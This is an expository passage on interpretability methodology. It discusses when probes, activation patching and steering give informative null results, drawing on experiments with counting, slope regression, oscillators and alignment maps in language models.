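Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran an interaction test on Qwen3.6-27B without training it to write down the variable. The prompt contains a table that assigns letters to languages, a passage in one of those languages, and the question of which letter matches the passage. Suppose the passage is in Japanese and the table assigns K to Japanese and V to Swedish. Mazaheri copied activations into the first prompt's run from a second prompt with a Swedish passage and a different table. If the copy transfers the language, the model should answer V, the letter for Swedish in the first table.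 If it transfers the finished answer, the model should give the letter for Swedish in the second table.

Copying the residual stream at layer 39 of 64, over the last twelve tokens of the question, made the model choose the predicted letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than it chose the other wrong letters on average. The model still gave the original answer about 55% of the time. When the copying was done at layer 48 or later, it gave the original answer only about a fifth of the time, and Mazaheri treats these later copies as replacing the late computation rather than changing one variable.

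Copying the whole state transfers much more than the language, so Mazaheri also removed the component along one direction, derived from the name of the second prompt's language. The predicted letter then appeared 11 to 19 percentage points less often. Removing an equally large component along a random direction had almost no effect. Part of the transfer therefore depends on the language-name direction, but at least half remains without that component.

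Mazaheri then compared the effect on the answer with the effect on a readout inside the network, a Jacobian lens. This lens works like the logit lens but first multiplies the activation by the average linear effect of the later layers. At layer 39, Mazaheri copied the residual stream, the output of the attention block, or the output of a single attention head. Each copy moved the name of the second prompt's language up the lens's ranking of the vocabulary by a factor of roughly 40 to 70. On a logarithmic scale, the three shifts were within 12% of one another.

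Copying the residual stream raised the score of the predicted letter relative to the other wrong letters by 2.56, while copying the attention block or the single head raised it by only 0.35 to 0.44. Copying the residual stream changed the answer to the predicted letter in 29 of 80 cases, compared with one case for the attention block and none for the single head. Across individual cases, the correlation between the shift in the readout and the shift in the answer was only 0.08 to 0.27.

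Researchers often check an edit by applying a probe or lens a few layers later. Mazaheri's comparison shows that an edited value can be clearly readable there but have little influence on the answer.

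## What a null result means when the output depends nonlinearly on the variable

In Mazaheri's experiments, copying a single attention head changed a readout inside the network but never switched the answer to the predicted letter. A researcher who saw only the answers would call this a null result and might conclude that the network does not use the variable. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the relation between the variable and the output.

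When the variable is exactly linearly tied to the output and the output is linear in the activation, pushing the activation along a well-fitted probe direction changes the output whether or not the network uses the variable. A null result must then come from a fault in the experiment. The probe may have found a direction with almost no variance, as OLS did in Emneby and colleagues' tests, or the output may not depend on the activation at the chosen site.

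When the relation is nonlinear, the experiment can be faultless and still produce a null, even though the network uses the variable.

### Four nulls in networks that use the variable

Let the output be y = s·z, where s is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. Raising z by 1 raises y by 1 on the first half and lowers it by 1 on the second, so the mean change is 0 although the mean absolute change is 1. The same cancellation would occur if a researcher edited an internal birth year and then averaged the changes in stated birth years with the changes in stated ages. A larger edit would leave the mean change at 0, and more data would only make the estimate of that mean more precise.

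Steering experiments produce effects of both signs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors fitted with several types of prompt all raised the average logit difference, but it fell for 29 to 43% of the samples. In the six datasets where steering worked worst, it fell for about half of the samples, and the average change was negative for some prompt types.

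However, mixed signs are not evidence that the model uses the variable, because a direction unrelated to the variable would also raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others. To show that an effect has cancelled, the researcher has to predict which inputs will have a higher output and which a lower one. In the example, the average of s times the change in y is 1 for the true edit and should be close to 0 for a random direction.

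Symmetry causes a similar problem. Let y = z², where z has mean 0 and variance 1. A step of size δ changes y by

(z + δ)² − z² = 2zδ + δ²

The first term averages to zero, so the mean change is δ², which is only 0.01 for a step of 0.1. The output for a single input changes much more, with y rising by 0.21 where z is 1 and falling by 0.19 where z is −1. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the mean is about 0.02, twice the size of the effect. A step of 1 gives a mean change of 1 with a standard error of 0.2, which is easy to detect.

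Many researchers score steering by subtracting the output after a negative push from the output after a positive one. Here that difference averages zero at every step size, because both pushes raise y by δ² on average. (By Stein's lemma, the reverse case, z = y², gives a probe that finds nothing.)

Saturation also hides effects. Let y be the sigmoid of z, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts a logit difference between two answers into a probability. Raising z from 0 to 1 moves y from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 moves y from 0.982 to 0.993, about a twentieth as far. If the model is confident on most test inputs, the average effect on the probability will be tiny. Measuring the logit difference, which rises by 1 in both cases, avoids this problem only if the sigmoid is the last step.

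The softmax that turns attention scores into weights is a saturating step inside the network. *AtP* (2024), which examines a fast method for estimating patching effects from gradients, found that the method missed many real effects when attention was saturated. Recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only the rest of the network corrected this. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). A weight of 0.01 grows to 0.027 when the score rises by 1, and to 0.50 when it rises by 4.6.

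In these three cases the network stores z itself. It might instead store z² in one entry of the activation and take the sign from elsewhere. If z is symmetric around zero, it has no correlation with z², so a linear probe on that entry can't detect z. A researcher who guesses the encoding can set the entry to 0.25, but this value fits both z = 0.5 and z = −0.5, and no linear edit of the entry can specify which one.

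### Editing a slope

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, encountered this encoding problem in a simple regression task. They generated 5,000 series, each with its own slope w and 65 values of x, all between −0.75 and 0.75. A transformer received pairs of x and y = wx, followed by a new x, and had to predict the new y. Kantamneni et al. trained 25 models with one to five layers and hidden sizes from 2 to 32. Each layer had one attention head and no normalisation.

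They call the slope w an intermediate, meaning a quantity that the network uses in its computation but that is neither an input nor an output. A network could do without w. Given one earlier pair, it could compute the ratio x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁, instead of computing the slope y₁/x₁ and multiplying by x₂. It could also store the slope in an unexpected form, for example by computing the size of the answer as √(w²x²).

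To allow for such forms, they introduced the Taylor probe. It searches for coefficients a₁ to a_n such that a linear map of the activation predicts

a₁w + a₂w² + … + a_n wⁿ

The models represented w linearly, quadratically or not at all, and higher-order terms added little. Larger models mostly encoded w linearly, while smaller ones often did not encode it. Three models showed signs of a quadratic encoding.

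A reverse probe predicts the activation from the slope w and w². If it explains most of the variance in an activation, the activation contains little information besides the slope. Kantamneni and colleagues also used the reverse probe for editing, by generating the activation that corresponds to a chosen slope.

They proposed four criteria for saying that a model uses a method with a given intermediate:

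1. The activations encode the intermediate.
2. Models that encode it better also perform better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some activation.
4. Editing the activation to a new value of the intermediate changes the output as the method predicts.

They count the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence.

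For the fourth criterion, they tried to make every model behave as if the slope were 0.5 in every series, and recovered the slope from the output by dividing by x:

ŵ = ŷ/x

The edit succeeded in 4 of the 25 models, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. In three of the partial successes, the response was linear. The other two had a quadratic encoding, and their recovered slopes appeared at both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the edit sets w² without changing the sign of w.

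Dividing by x matters because it exposes a push that only raises the output. Suppose the true slope is 0.2 and the researcher wants 0.5. Adding 0.15 to the output gives the right answer at x = 0.5 but not elsewhere:

| New x | Output before the edit | Output with slope 0.5 | Recovered slope | Output plus 0.15 | Recovered slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
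| −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

This is in effect an interaction test with x as the second input. Because x ranges evenly around zero, w and y are uncorrelated across the data, and they are linearly related only among inputs with the same x. The four successes are therefore much better evidence that a model uses the probed variable than a shifted birth year is.

The design does not completely remove the confound. A network could compute (x₂/x₁)·y₁ without ever computing a slope. Raising its stored value of y₁ by 0.1 when x₁ is 0.5 would raise the recovered slope by 0.2 at every x₂, just as editing a stored slope would. To distinguish this network from one that computes the slope, the researcher would also have to vary x₁.

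The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues state their fourth criterion as "if and only if", which would mean those 16 models do not use w. Some of them probably don't, since many small models had no detectable encoding. But the models predicted outputs for slopes steeper than any in training, so they must have taken information about the slope from the earlier pairs in some form.

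An edit can miss that information for several reasons. The model may hold estimates of the slope at many positions, in which case changing one leaves the others unchanged. The reverse probe also builds its activation from w and w² alone. If that activation replaces the original, as it did in the later experiments, the edit deletes everything else the original contained, possibly including the new x. Copying the activation from a series whose slope is 0.5 would show whether the site can pass on a new slope. If that copy worked in a model where the reverse probe failed, the problem would be the reverse probe.

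Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiment concerns a mass on a spring, or harmonic oscillator. The models received its position and velocity at a series of times and predicted the next pair. The experiment compared three numerical methods the models might use. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current position and velocity by the matrix e^(AΔt), where A describes the spring and Δt is the time step. The other two, a linear multistep method and a Taylor expansion, use AΔt and its powers as intermediates.

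| Measure, for a spring without friction | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding of the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Best share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the models probably use the matrix exponential. The other two methods' middling scores could be a by-product of this, because e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt. When they built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the other two methods scored about as well on encoding and explained variance as they had in the real models. So when two candidate variables are nonlinearly related, a variable the model doesn't use can still appear to be partly used.

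With friction, the evidence for all three methods weakened, and together they explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the models may use a method other than these three, or that predicting motion that dies away requires less precision, without concluding that the models have no method.

### A count that is readable but does not move the answer

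Dai and Fan (2026) found a much cleaner null in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, a study of counting. They gave large language models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a ridge probe at the last token of the prompt predicted held-out counts with an R² of at least 0.94 at all four depths tested.

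Dai and Fan changed the probe's reading by setting the activation's position along the probe direction to a range of other counts, and the models still gave the original answer at nearly every site. The edits were sizable. In one model, changing the reading by twenty items moved the last-layer activation by 57% of the distance between two genuine count states.

They then copied activations from a prompt with a different count (the donor). At the last layer, three versions of the copy gave very different results:

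| What came from the donor | Copies that transferred the first token of its answer |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 20 of 20 in every model |
| Whole activation except the position along the probe direction | the same as the whole activation |
| Position along the probe direction only | none |

The count and the correct answer are the same number, so their relationship is perfectly linear. The probe direction could still fail because the written answer is not a linear function of the activation. The model writes the token with the highest score, and each number has its own direction in the unembedding. When Dai and Fan moved an activation gradually from one count to another, the answer jumped about halfway along. In at least 72 of 79 pairs, no number in between ever had the top score.

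The successful copies show that intervening at the site can change the answer, but not that the network uses a count there. Dai and Fan isolated the part of the activation along the unembedding directions of the number tokens. In five of the six models, copying only that part transferred the donor's answer in every informative case. It also did so when the task was to repeat a number from the prompt or look one up in a list. By the last layer, the activation carries an answer that could have come from any of these tasks.

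Earlier in the network, even copying the whole activation at the last token had little effect, because later layers could recompute the count from the items. Dai and Fan therefore shifted the internal count at every item position from a chosen point in the sequence onwards. If the answer followed the shift exactly, it would rise by 1 for each item added. For each model, the table shows results for the most responsive of the four layers they tested.

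| Model | Layer | Rise in the answer per item added [95% interval] | Same edit, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 [0.32, 0.53] | −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 [0.13, 0.28] | 0.00 |
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 [0.33, 0.74] | −0.24 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 12 of 52 | 0.07 [0.02, 0.14] | −0.01 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 19 of 40 | 0.02 [0.00, 0.06] | 0.02 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 19 of 80 | 0.05 [0.01, 0.10] | 0.00 |

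Three of the six models responded, even though editing the last token had affected them no more than the others. A researcher who had edited only the last token would have concluded that none of the six uses its internal count. Dai and Fan do not rule out that the other three also use theirs. Those models may read the count at a layer between the ones tested, or by a route that the edit did not affect.

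### Compensation and redundant causes

Later layers can also cancel some or all of an edit's effect. If an edit adds 1 to the output and a later layer subtracts 0.8 in response, the researcher measures only 0.2. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer in a language model was disabled, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same when single attention heads were disabled, on ordinary text as well as on special tasks. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its strength varied between heads, so it should shrink an effect more often than remove it entirely.

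How much later layers compensate for an edit may depend on its size. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's layers draw activations towards regions typical of real text, which they call basins. In Llama 3 8B, they found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying, and steering a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. On this account, later layers may correct a small push, while a larger one moves the activation into another basin. Steering also worked better when they chose the strength separately for each input so that the activation landed in the intended basin. A null result at one fixed strength could therefore mean that the push was too small to move most inputs' activations into another basin.

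Models can also correct themselves in the text they write. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that a model steered off topic sometimes returned to the question, which reduced the effect of steering without eliminating it. Dai and Fan saw a more complete recovery when they edited gemma-4-26b's internal record of where some objects were. The edit changed the model's immediate answers, but when the model could reason in writing first, it reread the history and placed the object correctly in 38 of 39 cases. Scoring only the final answers would have produced a null result even though the edit had worked.

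Redundancy can produce a null result even when later layers don't respond to the intervention. Suppose a network stores z in two places and computes y as the larger of the two copies. If both copies are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, so someone who ran only one of these experiments might conclude that the copy they changed has no effect on y. But y does change if both copies are set to 0, or if both start at 0 and one is raised. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that standard interventions systematically miss such causes because they test whether the output would have been different without one component.

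The counting experiments contain a likely example. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last few items in a sequence with those from a donor sequence, then added more items and asked for the total. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the activations of the last one, two or four items had no effect. When they replaced those of the last eight, the model continued exactly from the donor's count in 10 of 13 test cases.

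Mueller also points out that if A causes B and B causes C, A need not cause C. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A researcher who removes the boulder and checks only for survival gets a null result, even though the hiker responded to the boulder.

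The remedy is to measure something between the edit and the output. Mueller did this when studying how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found an internal feature for "the next item in a series" but no sign of how the network computed it, because it scored components by their effect on the output. Mueller instead scored them by their effect on the feature, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences. For a birth year, a researcher could similarly check whether an edit changes a later comparison or age calculation inside the network, even if the final answer stays the same.

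### The danger of making the edit more flexible

If a linear edit fails because the encoding is nonlinear, one option is to try a nonlinear edit. DAS rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates. A more flexible version replaces the rotation with any invertible function, called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, this version can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

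The theorem also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network must also be large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, an unlimited map can in effect identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer.

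Sutter and colleagues showed that a trained map can come close to this. They used sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk, with the order of the names as the hypothesised variable. When the map was a reversible neural network, interventions on untrained language models agreed with the hypothesis in 100% of cases. They also obtained alignments in trained models too small to do the task. A researcher who responded to a null result by making the map more powerful would eventually "find" the variable in a network that had learned nothing.

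Two results from Sutter and colleagues offer some protection. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Rotations, by contrast, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

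*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the right restriction depends on what the explanation is for. To predict behaviour on new inputs, the map should identify parts of the network that handle those inputs in the same way. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers should treat prices in Canadian dollars and Turkish lira alike. This is a sensible answer to the theorem, because a map that only memorised its training cases would fail on such variants. The researcher still has to decide which variants a genuine variable should handle.

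Linear maps are not completely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model that makes verbs agree with the number of the subject and also happens to encode the subject's gender, which has no effect on the verb. Suppose the activation has one entry for gender, −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another for number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Copying the component along (1, 1)/√2 from a sentence about a woman into one about a man gives

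(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The number entry has changed from singular to plural, although both sentences were singular. The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb. The model normally uses the number direction, unlike the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' example. DAS found such combinations in real models, on agreement and on two-digit addition, when using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. *Parasite Features* therefore treats a high intervention score as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

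### What makes a null result informative

A null result is worth interpreting only if the same experiment could have produced an effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) includes a positive control that tests this. The experiment steered the model Pythia-1.4B away from the answer it had given and towards the one a probe read from its activations. Early in training, this did not improve accuracy, which went from 25.5% to 23.8%. Steering towards the right answer at the same site corrected 239 of 298 mistakes, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. Later layers could therefore respond to an edit at that site, so the null must have had another cause, and the probe's choice of target is an obvious candidate.

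Whole-state patching is a more general control. If copying the entire activation does not change the output, a null result from a single direction at that site is uninformative, because the network may have other copies of the variable or may compute it again later. The researcher should then patch several positions or layers together. If copying the entire activation changes the output but patching the direction does not, the null result is evidence against that direction, but the network may still encode the variable along other directions or nonlinearly.

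Researchers should examine the effects on single inputs before averaging them. If they know how the output should change, they can compare each change with its predicted sign and size, as dividing by x did for the slopes. Without a prediction, they have reason to suspect cancellation if the changes are more spread out than those produced by random directions of the same length. Testing several step sizes in both directions can help reveal effects hidden by symmetry, saturation or basins, but an effect that appears only after a push far beyond the natural range may come from a pathway the network does not normally use.

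The last requirement is a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude effects that would matter. Suppose we expect a variable to change the output by 0.5, and the measured changes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With 25 inputs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, which includes the expected effect. With 2,500 inputs, it runs from about −0.08 to 0.08, which rules out an average effect of 0.5. But in the cancellation example, the interval would narrow around zero at the same rate even though every output moved by 1.

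Dai and Fan's result for qwen3.6-35b meets most of these requirements. They tried shifts of up to eight items in both directions, and the interval of 0.00 to 0.06 excludes anything close to the full effect of 1. The same edit had worked in three other models, which makes a flaw in the method less likely. The result is good evidence that the answer does not follow that part of the activation at layer 19, but the model may still read the count at a layer they did not test.
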